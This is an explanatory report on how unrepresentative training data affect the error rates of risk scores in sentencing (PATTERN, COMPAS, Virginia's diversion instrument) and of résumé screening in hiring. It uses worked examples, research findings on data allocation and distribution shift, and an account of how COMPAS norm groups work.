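# Unrepresentative training data and its effect on AI in sentencing and hiring

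## What unrepresentative training data means, and where sentencing and hiring use it

Training data are the past cases from which a statistical model learns how information about a person relates to an outcome. They are unrepresentative when the mix of people in them differs from the mix of people the model is later used on, or when they include too few members of a group for the model to learn that group's patterns well. A model trained on such data may be less accurate for some people than for others. This matters in criminal justice, where officials use scores that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and in hiring, where employers use software to sort applicants.

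Critics often blame "biased data" for unequal results in these settings. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, object that the phrase covers too many separate problems to help solve them. Two questions need separate answers. How much of the inequality by gender, race, age and sexual orientation comes from who is in the data, rather than from what the data record about them? And does it help to change who builds and who uses the system? The second answer depends partly on the first, because when a more diverse team gathers a more diverse sample, the new sample can correct only the inequality that the old one caused.

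### From past cases to a score

A risk assessment tool uses a score to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses one called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which adds up points for 15 items, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and programmes completed. For example, a man aged 26 to 29 receives 28 points for age, and 21 once he turns 30, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. On the men's scale for general reoffending, totals run from −22 to 109. A score of up to 5 is minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and above 54 high. Women have a separate scale and cut points.

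The developers set the points using data on people who had left prison earlier, for whom they knew both the 15 items and what happened afterwards. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its label. PATTERN's label for general reoffending is any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drink- or drug-driving. Training means choosing the points so that people who had the outcome tend to score higher than people who did not. Staff then apply the same fixed points to prisoners whose outcomes are not yet known. These prisoners are the target population, and the score is useful only to the extent that the link between items and outcome in the earlier group also holds for them.

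A résumé screener follows the same steps. Suppose an employer has 10,000 old applications, each with a recruiter's rating, which serves as the label. Software turns every résumé into features, such as job titles, degrees, years of experience or the words themselves, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weight on each feature until the predicted ratings are close to the real ones. When a new application arrives, the model predicts the rating it would have received, and the recruiter reads the applications in order, starting with the highest predicted rating.

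In Suresh and Guttag's notation, X stands for the true characteristics of everyone in a population of size N, and Y for their true outcomes. A sampling function s picks the n people who end up in the data. A function r turns their characteristics into recorded features X̂, and a function t turns their outcomes into recorded labels Ŷ. The developer wants the function f from X to Y, but the model learns f̂, from X̂ to Ŷ. Changing s can correct who is in the data, but not errors that r or t introduce into what is recorded about them.

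### Three faults that go by one name

Representation bias occurs when a group's share or range of cases in the training data is too small for the model to learn that group well. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) illustrates how to measure it with a file of 600 job applicants, of whom 100 have a high-school education, 300 a bachelor's degree and 200 a master's. The high-school group's allocation, or fraction of the training data, is one sixth. Its representation rate, or size relative to the largest group, is 100/300, or 0.33. A developer may also set a minimum number of cases per group, called data coverage. If the minimum is 150, the high-school group falls short regardless of its share.

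The floor matters because a sample can match the population exactly and still include too few people from a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it will also make up 5% of a representative sample, but Suresh and Guttag still expect the model to be less robust for that group. Data can also come from the wrong place or time, even when they include many people from a group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a dataset that represents Boston well but Indianapolis badly, or Boston thirty years ago but not today. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the target population, either in who appears or in how features relate to outcomes. A county court that buys a risk score built in another state could have this problem.

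Historical bias is different because the data accurately record a world in which groups were treated unequally. A model that learns faithfully from them reproduces that inequality. Suresh and Guttag, discussing image search, cite the fact that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. A model trained on complete, accurate records of those executives' careers would learn what an executive looks like almost entirely from men.

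Measurement bias arises when a label or feature measures the real quantity less accurately in one group than in another. In the courts, the standard example is the use of arrests to measure crime. Where police patrol a neighbourhood heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests, so an arrest record means something different for the people who live there. Suresh and Guttag count prior arrests, and arrests of friends and family, among the mismeasured inputs of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In recruitment, the usual concern is the rating given to candidates. If recruiters rated women below their real ability, the label suffers from measurement bias. If the women really did have less experience because earlier employers had shut them out, the label may be right and the bias is historical, though the résumés could look the same in both cases.

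A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. An engineer has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She adds pictures of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts human ratings of job candidates and rarely picks women. He collects many more rated women, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones and only give it more evidence for that bias. The same reasoning limits what a better sample can do in courts and hiring.

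Suresh and Guttag list three further sources of harm beyond data collection. Aggregation bias occurs when a single model serves groups in which the same feature means different things, which is one argument for PATTERN's separate scales for men and women. Evaluation bias occurs when the people missing from the training data are also missing from the test data, so nobody notices the failure. Deployment bias occurs when officials use a tool for a purpose it was not built for, as when a court consults a prediction of future crime to decide the length of a sentence. They stress that several of these can affect one system at once.

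### Counting the errors

We need a measure of how well a model works before we can say that it works worse for one group. The table below shows 100 typical men released from federal prison. Its figures are rounded from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which followed 35,136 men released in fiscal year 2019. "Flagged" means that PATTERN put the man at medium or high risk of general reoffending.

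| | New arrest or return within three years | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 38 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 47%. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, here 33 plus 38, or 71%. The false positive rate is the share of men who were not arrested but were flagged by the tool, out of all who were not arrested. Here that is 15 of 53, or about 29% before the counts were rounded. The false negative rate is the share of arrested men whom the tool missed, here 14 of 47, or 30%.

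Accuracy alone can mislead when the outcome is rare. About 19% of the same men had a new arrest for violence. Based on the error rates that the National Institute of Justice gives, the violence scale classifies about 65 in 100 men correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 81 in 100, but it would miss every violent reoffender.

AUC avoids this problem because it measures ranking and needs no cut point. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PATTERN's AUC for general reoffending is 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women, so it ranks both about equally well. But its false positive rate is 11% for women and 29% for men, and its false negative rate is 64% for women and 30% for men. The women's scale has its own cut points, which flag only about one woman in five. Two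 groups can therefore have very different error rates even if the model learned neither of them badly.

A risk tool is calibrated when predicted risk matches the observed rate, so that about 30% of people scored at 30% have the outcome. PATTERN gives points instead of percentages, so the test is whether people with equal scores reoffend at the same rate in each group, and they do not. GAO, citing the 2024 revalidation, reports that the tool overpredicted general reoffending by more than 6 percent for Black men, 4 percent for Hispanic men and more than 9 percent for Asian men, relative to white men. It underpredicted by nearly 13 percent for Native American men. These comparisons treat rearrest as an accurate measure of reoffending. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the true overprediction for them is larger. The Justice Department is considering replacing rearrest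 with reconviction, but GAO found it too early to tell whether the data will be usable.

Employers can rarely make such a table for hiring, because they do not see how the people they rejected would have performed. Auditors therefore often use the impact ratio instead, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a screener advances 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.67. The ratio measures unequal selection but does not show whether any particular choice was a mistake.

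### Risk scores in sentencing, supervision and release

Virginia uses a risk score at sentencing. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the state legislature asked in 1994 for an instrument to identify the 25% of prison- or jail-bound drug and property offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them another sanction. The instrument has covered felony larceny, fraud and drug cases statewide since July 2002. Those offence groups made up 10,550 of the 17,866 sentencing-guideline cases in fiscal year 2025. That is an upper limit on the instrument's use, because it applies only to people otherwise headed for incarceration. Since the instrument is meant to divert low-risk people, a false positive means that a low-risk person loses a chance to stay out of prison.

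PATTERN is used after sentencing, on people in federal prison. Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) counts 141,209 federal prisoners with a PATTERN score at the end of 2024. The tool classed 55% as minimum or low risk, 19% as medium and 26% as high. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days in good standing, or 15 days if they have stayed at minimum or low risk over two assessments. Those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before any credit is applied. The tool classed 59% of Black prisoners as medium or high risk, compared with 35% of white prisoners, and 47% of men, compared with 17% of women. Among prisoners aged 65 or over, 93% were at minimum or low risk. These gaps reflect both real differences in reoffending and errors in the tool, and the percentages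 alone don't show how much each contributes.

The state data are older. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, from 2017, gathered answers from 43 states. Most of them had a standard statewide tool for planning in prison (89%), for release decisions (84%), and for supervision on parole (90%) and probation (78%). Local jurisdictions more often chose the tools used before trial. The scan also asked about validation, which means testing a tool's predictions against real outcomes in people whose data were not used to build it. Of the tools that states had bought, 58% had not been validated on the local population. These percentages are based on small numbers of states, often around ten, but the lack of validation matters because distribution shift would go unnoticed without it.

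The law review article *Judging Risk* found that decision-makers often don't use risk tools consistently, so unequal predictions may not lead to equally unequal sentences.

### Which steps of recruitment employers automate

SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations, and 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees, used AI somewhere in human resources. Across organisations of all sizes, 27% used it in recruiting. Common uses are routine tasks such as extracting information from résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. Matching candidates to jobs, the use closest to a selection decision, appears among the more advanced uses. The percentages are approximate because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives its sample as 1,908 in one place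 and 1,722 in another.

Companies that sell help with résumés report much higher numbers. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* describes an August 2025 survey by Resume.org of 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. About 57% said their company used AI in hiring, and of those companies, 79% used it to review résumés, 66% for assessments and 34% for interviews. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a 2026 survey by Resume Genius in which nearly 80% of hiring managers said they used AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, so a manager who drafts interview questions with a chatbot may well count as a user in one but not in another. SHRM's 27% is the safer estimate of the share of organisations that have adopted AI for recruiting, though it may miss managers who use AI on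 their own.

How often software rejects people is even less certain. HR Dive, covering what appears to be the Resume.org survey, reports that 35% of companies using AI reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and another 39% only at the first stage. In the Resume Genius survey, only 6% of managers said AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. Both figures could be right if a person nominally approves most of the rejections the software proposes. A further 19% of those managers said AI screens out some candidates by rules that humans set. A fixed rule, such as a minimum number of years in a job, is not learned from training data, so more representative data would not change whom it excludes.

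## How a group's small share of the data raises the model's error for that group

An algorithm that learns a score from past cases can have a higher error rate on a small group for two reasons. The data may include too few of the group's members to estimate its pattern reliably, or the algorithm may fit one rule to groups that need different rules. Collecting more data in the same proportions helps only with the first problem.

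### One rule fitted to two groups

A hypothetical employer has test scores and later job ratings for 1,000 past recruits, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The recruits who did the job well were those who scored above 60 in group A and above 50 in group B, perhaps because the wording of the test put group B at a disadvantage. In each group, 20% of recruits scored between 50 and 60, which is 180 people in A and 20 in B. The algorithm has to set a single cut-off for everyone.

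A cut-off of 60 classifies everyone in A correctly but wrongly rejects 20 people in B. Lowering it to 50 corrects those 20 errors but wrongly accepts 180 people from A. Training minimises the total number of errors, so it results in a cut-off of 60. If scores are evenly spaced between 50 and 60, a compromise is no better, because each point taken off the cut-off corrects two errors in B and adds 18 in A. The model therefore misclassifies 2% of people overall, but 20% of group B and nobody in group A.

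If the employer doubles the sample to 1,800 people from A and 200 from B, A's cut-off produces 40 errors and B's produces 360, so training still picks A's cut-off and B's error rate stays at 20%. Changing the proportions only moves the errors between groups. With 500 people from each group, either cut-off produces 100 errors, and once B is the majority, training picks B's cut-off of 50 and the errors fall on A. To eliminate the errors, the employer needs a model that can apply a different cut-off to B, and that model needs to be given each person's group or a feature that stands in for it.

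### Too few cases to learn from

To set a separate cut-off for B, the employer must estimate it from B's 100 recruits. A different 100 recruits would give a somewhat different cut-off, and the smaller the sample, the more the estimate depends on who happened to be in it.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put this into a formula. They start from the model's risk, which is its expected error on new people. The risk for the whole population is an average of the group risks, weighted by each group's share γ of the population:

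R = γ_A R_A + γ_B R_B

They then assume that each group's risk falls with the amount of data roughly as follows:

R_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training cases from group g, and n is the total from all groups. The own-group term, which has the constant σ_g², shrinks only when the developer adds cases from group g. The shared term, which has the constant τ_g², shrinks when the developer adds cases from any group. The exponents p and q set how quickly these two terms shrink. The floor δ_g remains however much data there is.

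Rolf and colleagues illustrate the two shrinking terms with a linear model in which the features have the same effect in both groups but the starting level differs. Data from either group help estimate the shared effects, but only data from group g help estimate that group's starting level.

With a fixed total of n cases, a developer can choose α_g, the fraction that comes from each group g. This choice affects only the own-group terms, not the shared term or the floor. At the best allocation, swapping one case from A for one from B does not change the total error, so γ_g σ_g² / α_g^(p+1) must be the same for every group. The best α_g is therefore proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

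If a minority makes up 10% of the population, p = 1 and the constants are equal, the minority and majority allocations are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, so the minority should supply 25% of the data. The table compares three ways of collecting 1,000 cases. Both constants are 10, so a group with 100 cases has an own-group term of 10 percentage points. The table omits the shared term and the floor.

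| Minority's share of the data | Minority cases | Added error, minority (points) | Added error, majority (points) | Added error, whole population (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 250 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the minority's share of the data from 10% to 25% cuts its added error by 60% and raises the majority's by 20%, which lowers the added error for the population as a whole. This happens because each extra case helps less as a group's sample grows. Starting from 100 minority and 900 majority cases, one more minority case lowers the population's added error nine times as much as one more majority case. An equal split removes the gap between the groups, and the population's added error is no higher than under proportional sampling. A developer who cares only about average accuracy therefore still has a reason to oversample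 the minority.

How much to oversample depends on p and on each group's constant, which developers rarely know. If p is 0.2 instead of 1, the best share is about 14%, and going from 100 to 250 minority cases cuts the minority's added error by only 17%. If p is 1 but the minority's constant is a ninth of the majority's, because its pattern is easier to learn, the best share is the same as its population share, 10%. Rolf and colleagues prove that when the constants are equal, a group of average size or smaller should supply at least its population share of the data.

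The own-group term depends on the group's number of cases, which can be large even when its share of the data is small. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) tabulates 2019 census records of working people by state. Black people make up 4% of California's records and 30% of Mississippi's, but California's file is so much bigger that it includes about 8,500 Black workers, compared with 3,900 in Mississippi's. Montana's file includes only 20, so a model trained on it alone could learn almost nothing specific to Black workers.

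When a group makes up a small share of the training data, a few wrong labels may more easily flip the model's predictions for its members. In *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) supposed that a few training labels were wrong and checked, for each new person, whether some choice of wrong labels would flip the prediction. In income data from Wisconsin, where 2.6% of the people are Black, predictions for Black people were much easier to flip than predictions for white people. The gap was similar in Oregon, which also has few Black residents, and small in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland. When Meyer and colleagues allowed errors only in Black people's labels, predictions for white people in Wisconsin became far harder to flip, while those for Black people remained about as easy to flip as before. Predictions for Black people there seem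 to depend on a small number of Black people's records. Five states are too few to establish that scarcity is the cause, and Meyer and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

Fragile predictions also occur outside small groups. In the same test on records of people whom courts had scored with COMPAS, about a dozen wrong labels among 4,936 could flip roughly 8% of predictions.

### Experiments that change the mix

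Rolf and colleagues tested their formula on five datasets. They held the total number of training cases fixed, varied the mix from all one group to all the other, and measured each group's error. They then varied the total as well and estimated the formula's constants and exponents, allowing the exponents to differ between groups. The last column below shows how much doubling a group's cases reduces its own-group term, calculated from each estimated exponent.

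| Data | What the model predicts | Groups | Reduction from doubling the group's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Moves by air or by land | Animals / vehicles | 28% / 31% |
| Images of skin lesions | Malignant or benign | Aged 55 and over / under 55 | 13% / 9% |
| Book reviews | Star rating | History / fantasy | 5% / 1% |
| Online courses | Whether the student earns a certificate | Up to secondary education / beyond | 9% / 5% |
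| 1994 census | Income above $50,000 | Women / men | 1% / 14% |

Total error barely changed over a wide middle range of mixes, while the error for each group often changed a good deal. Total error rose sharply only near the extremes. In the photographs, this happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and in the skin images, when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. A developer who watches only total error could therefore choose a mix that is bad for one group without noticing, when a better mix would usually have raised total error little.

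In the three datasets without images, which are closer to a court file or a job application, the shared term had a larger constant and a larger exponent than the own-group term. Because of the larger exponent, doubling the whole dataset cut the shared term by a bigger fraction than doubling a group's own cases cut the own-group term. For women in the census data, doubling the number of women barely changed the own-group term.

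These estimates are imprecise, however. In the photographs, the shared constant for animals was close to zero with a standard deviation above one million, so very different values fit the data about equally well. Rolf and colleagues also tried using the formula to plan data collection. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, estimated the curves, and picked the mix that should give the lowest error for whichever genre did worse. On average, this mix produced a lower error for the worse genre than either proportional or equal sampling, without raising total error. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% when the new dataset was the size of the pilot, and from almost nothing to 82% when it was eight times as large. An employer or a state agency with one pilot sample could not rely on such a recommendation.

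The skin images also violated the formula's assumption that extra data never hurts. One contributing study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images were benign. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Groups that lose nothing when left out

In Rolf's experiments, the model did better on each group when it was trained on more of that group's data, even if only slightly. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found many groups for which the mix of groups in the training data made no difference. They used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. They trained a model on a random sample that included every group, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 11 training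 sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

They summarised each result as a slope, the change in a group's accuracy as its share of the data goes from 0 to 100%. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The table gives the average slopes for some of the groupings, using balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. The random splits show how large a slope can arise by chance.

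| Task | Grouping | Slope, whole model fine-tuned | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| | White or non-white | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| | Under or over 60 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| | Random split | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| | Under or over 50 | 0.049 | −0.011 |
| | Dataset the image came from | 0.129 | 0.020 |
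| | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Toxic comments | Mentions gender | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| | Random split | 0.008 | −0.001 |

The balance of men and women in the training data hardly affected accuracy on the X-rays but did affect it on the skin lesions, so these results don't show whether models in general need balanced data on men and women. Comments that mention sexual orientation made up only 3% of the original data, and the model became much better at judging them when trained on more of them. That improvement is in judging comments about a topic, and it doesn't measure accuracy for gay or bisexual people themselves.

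Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for the differences: the sensitive groups were scarce in the initial training data, the initial model did badly on them, or one outcome was much more common than the other among them. None of these predicted the slopes consistently across datasets, although the last two were strong predictors for the comments. Patients with medical devices visible in their X-rays were scarce in the initial data, but adding more of them in fine-tuning brought no improvement.

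Alloula and colleagues' own explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. Before a neural network gives its answer, its inner layers turn each input into a list of numbers called a representation. Under the hypothesis, a group's share of the data should matter only if the model represents the group's members differently from other people with the same outcome. They measure this difference with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap.

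Alloula and colleagues illustrated this with images of digits, a case where the right answer is known. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the images differed in colour and in whether the digit was above or below 5. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the model represented red and green digits almost identically. When fine-tuned on one colour, it worked equally well on the other. But a model that has seen only low digits has not learned what an odd high digit looks like. The model's representations of high and low digits were about twice as far apart as those of the two colours, and accuracy on either the high or the low digits fell sharply when that set was left out of fine-tuning.

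They also prove a limit for models in which only the last layer changes. If the distance between two groups with the same outcome is at most ε, then changing each group's share of the training data can alter a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can rise or fall by at most 4 percentage points. However, a large distance between the groups doesn't guarantee a large effect.

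The evidence for the other direction is experimental. The distance between the groups' representations was correlated with the slope in the X-rays, skin images and comments, including when Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, so that the models had never seen a group that was left out. When they altered the training to bring the groups' representations closer together, the distance fell by about 13% and the slope went from 0.01 to 0.00. That supports a causal link, but the effect was tiny to begin with.

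These results fit the formula better than they first appear to. Rolf and colleagues note that if group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model accounts for this correctly, the own-group constant is zero and every allocation is equally good. In the recruitment example, if both groups needed a cut-off of 60, the employer could leave B out of the data without increasing the model's error. Developers can use the hypothesis to look for such cases before collecting more data. However, none of the four tasks involves hiring or sentencing, and the test treats the recorded outcomes as correct, which is a strong assumption when the outcome is an arrest.

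### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a broader way to diagnose a gap between two groups by dividing each group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the error that arises because the model's predictions depend on which sample the developer happened to draw. Bias, in the narrow statistical sense used here, is the error that remains because this type of model cannot express the best rule, even on average over many samples. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the features available. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same division and notes that modelling choices can reduce bias and variance but not noise.

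The gap between two groups is then the size of

(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)

and each part has its own remedy. More cases from the group reduce variance. A more flexible model reduces bias, such as group B's 20% error under A's cut-off. Only new features reduce noise: if years of experience predict performance well for men and poorly for women who took career breaks, the employer needs to know something else about the women. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors without extra information unless it adds bias or variance, which usually means making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones.

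The remedies can also work against each other. Training a separate model for each group would solve the problem of the two cut-offs, but when Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, error rates rose in both groups. Each model had fewer cases to learn from, and the resulting increase in variance outweighed any reduction in bias.

Developers can find out which problem they have by plotting a learning curve, which shows the group's error against the number of training cases. If the curve is still falling, more data will help. Once it is flat, the remaining error comes from bias or noise, which are hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues drew such curves for a model that uses 1994 census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3% of the lower-earning women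 and 11% of the lower-earning men. Increasing the training cases from 1,000 to 10,000 shrank the gap in missed high earners by 40%. But the curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false positives, where the gap would be as large as it was at the start.

The model missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs, compared with 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The gap among managers may be larger because "manager" covers different jobs for women and men. If so, using more specific job categories would help more than adding data on more managers.

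In a different dataset, a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews had a mean squared error of 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Its learning curves suggested that adding more reviews of books by the less represented sex could close the gap completely.

Group size alone is a poor guide to which group will have the higher error. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, had the lowest error, and patients recorded as "other", who made up 15%, had the highest. White patients made up 71% and fell in between. In the census data, women were about a third of the sample but had the lower overall error rate, because few of them earned over $50,000, which made their incomes easier to predict.

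### Models moved from one place to another

Under distribution shift, the people being scored come from a different population than the training data. In the cases so far, both came from the same population, even if the mix differed. In one form, called covariate shift, the people differ but the link between features and outcome stays the same. Suppose the employer uses its cut-off of 60 in a town where 90% of applicants belong to group B. The error rate is still 20% for group B and 0% for the other group, but the overall rate rises from 2% to 18%. In the other form, the link itself changes, so the same test score, degree or job title goes with a different outcome in the new place.

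Much of the evidence comes from datasets that researchers built from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to replace the 1994 file. The datasets cover every state and several years, so researchers can train a model in one state and test it in another. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) found both forms of shift when an income model moves from New York to South Dakota. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared moves between states and between years, and found that real changes fit the textbook forms only approximately.

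*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) tested a model trained on Californian incomes in four other states. The model overestimated the mean income in all four, by 8% in Massachusetts, 14% in Texas, 23% in Oregon and 29% in Alabama. If workers in Alabama earn less than Californians with the same recorded features, adding more Californian data would only make the model more precise about how those features relate to income in California.

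A model's average loss of accuracy can hide a larger loss in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model that predicts public health insurance. When moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, the model lost 13.7% of its accuracy overall, but 19.4% in a subgroup containing about half of Louisiana's records. The paper also examined a hospital readmission model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Part of that model's loss came from an error in how one feature had been extracted. After the researchers corrected the error, differences in the patient population no longer explained a significant drop in accuracy for any subgroup.

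Ghodsi and colleagues tested how racial gaps change when a model is moved, by training a simple income model in each state and in Puerto Rico, testing it in all the others, and comparing error rates for white people, Black people and everyone else. These local models usually had larger racial gaps than a model trained on the whole country, but the national model had gaps too, the wider one between white and Black people. California's model had among the smaller gaps in both comparisons, and Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that the state's large number of Black workers helped. Puerto Rico's model also had a small gap in how often it missed high earners, but for a bad reason. Only about 12% of people in its data earned over $50,000, and it predicted low incomes for high earners in the minority groups.

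Pooling data from several places doesn't always help. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) added Puerto Rican records to the training data of an income model. As more records were added, the model's error for Texas fell and then rose, while its error for Washington state only rose.

Sometimes accurate prediction requires conflicting rules for two places, as it did for the two groups of recruits. *PASM* (2026) trained models on 100 Floridians to predict who would evacuate before a hurricane, then tested the models in Georgia. It scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.33 for XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, and from 0.74 to 0.57 for the language model GPT-5-mini. The relationship between evacuation and features such as how well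 a household had prepared varied by state, so a single model that learned the dominant pattern would be wrong about people in states where that pattern didn't hold.

A court or employer that buys a model can check for covariate shift before using it by comparing the features of its own defendants or applicants with those in the training data. It can detect a change in the relationship between features and outcomes only once it has recorded outcomes for its own defendants or applicants.

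## Risk scores used on people unlike those they were built on

In 2012, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections chose COMPAS, a risk tool from the company Northpointe, for statewide use. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court had to decide in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* whether a judge could consider a COMPAS score at sentencing. Nobody had yet completed a study of how well the tool predicted reoffending in Wisconsin. A COMPAS score depends on data about other people, which determine the weights that turn a person's answers into a raw score and supply the norm group, the reference sample against which the software ranks that raw score.

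### From answers to a decile

Staff complete a COMPAS assessment from a person's criminal file and an interview. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, but its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the form of the calculation for the violence scale:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

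Each w is a weight that Northpointe set, using its own study data, according to how strongly the item predicted new offences against people. The data at first covered people on probation or awaiting sentence, and Northpointe later adapted the scale for people leaving prison. A separate scale for general reoffending relies mainly on criminal record, criminal associates, drug involvement and early delinquency. It was originally built to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

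Raw scores on the general scale ran from −2.84 to 1.87 in Northpointe's norm data, and a raw score is hard to interpret by itself. The software therefore sorts the norm group's scores from lowest to highest, divides them into ten groups of roughly equal size, called deciles, and reports the decile a new person's score falls into. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

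An agency can choose among eight norm groups, which cover prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite of all three, with separate versions for men and women. The table shows how this choice can change a person's risk level. The first row gives the highest raw score in each decile for Northpointe's composite group of both sexes. The second row gives the same for a hypothetical prison group whose scores are 0.3 higher.

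| Highest raw score in decile | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite group | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hypothetical prison group | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A man with a raw score of 0.25 is in decile 8 of the composite norm group, so the report to the judge shows him as high risk. In the prison norm group he is in decile 6, which is medium risk, even though his answers and his chance of reoffending are the same. A decile is a rank, so about 30% of any norm group falls into deciles 8 to 10 however many of its members reoffend. Northpointe tells users that if the norm group consists of very violent people, a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence.

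### Where the norm group came from

Northpointe drew its composite group from about 30,000 assessments that agencies carried out between January 2004 and November 2005. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, an undated draft by the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, describes this group and compares it with Wisconsin's own assessments from July 2012 to August 2013.

| | Composite norm group | Wisconsin, community supervision | Wisconsin, prisons |
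|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 7,381 | 17,593 | 3,546 |
| Median age | 31.0 | 29.4 | 32.1 |
| White | 61.6% | 69.7% | 47.9% |
| Black | 24.9% | 21.2% | 39.9% |
| Latino | 10.3% | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| Native American | not given | 4.2% | 3.3% |

The composite group matches the national proportions of people on probation, in jail, and in prison or on parole, but each state supplied only some of these categories. Michigan and Ohio supplied people in jail, Georgia supplied prisoners, Wyoming supplied prisoners and parolees, and California supplied people at or near release on parole. New York supplied everyone on probation, who make up 52.6% of the group, and no one in the group came from Wisconsin.

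People under community supervision in Wisconsin scored lower than the composite group on every scale, and Wisconsin's prisoners scored higher. The department attributed this to the composite group's makeup, since prisoners would be expected to score higher than a sample that is half probationers. The draft recommended ranking people against earlier Wisconsin assessments instead and adding new assessments each August.

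If the department ranked prisoners only against other prisoners, their deciles would fall on average, and those of people under community supervision would rise. The weights would stay the same, so raw scores would not predict reoffending any better. Re-norming changes how many people a tool labels high risk, but only data on later offences can show whether those people reoffend more than the rest.

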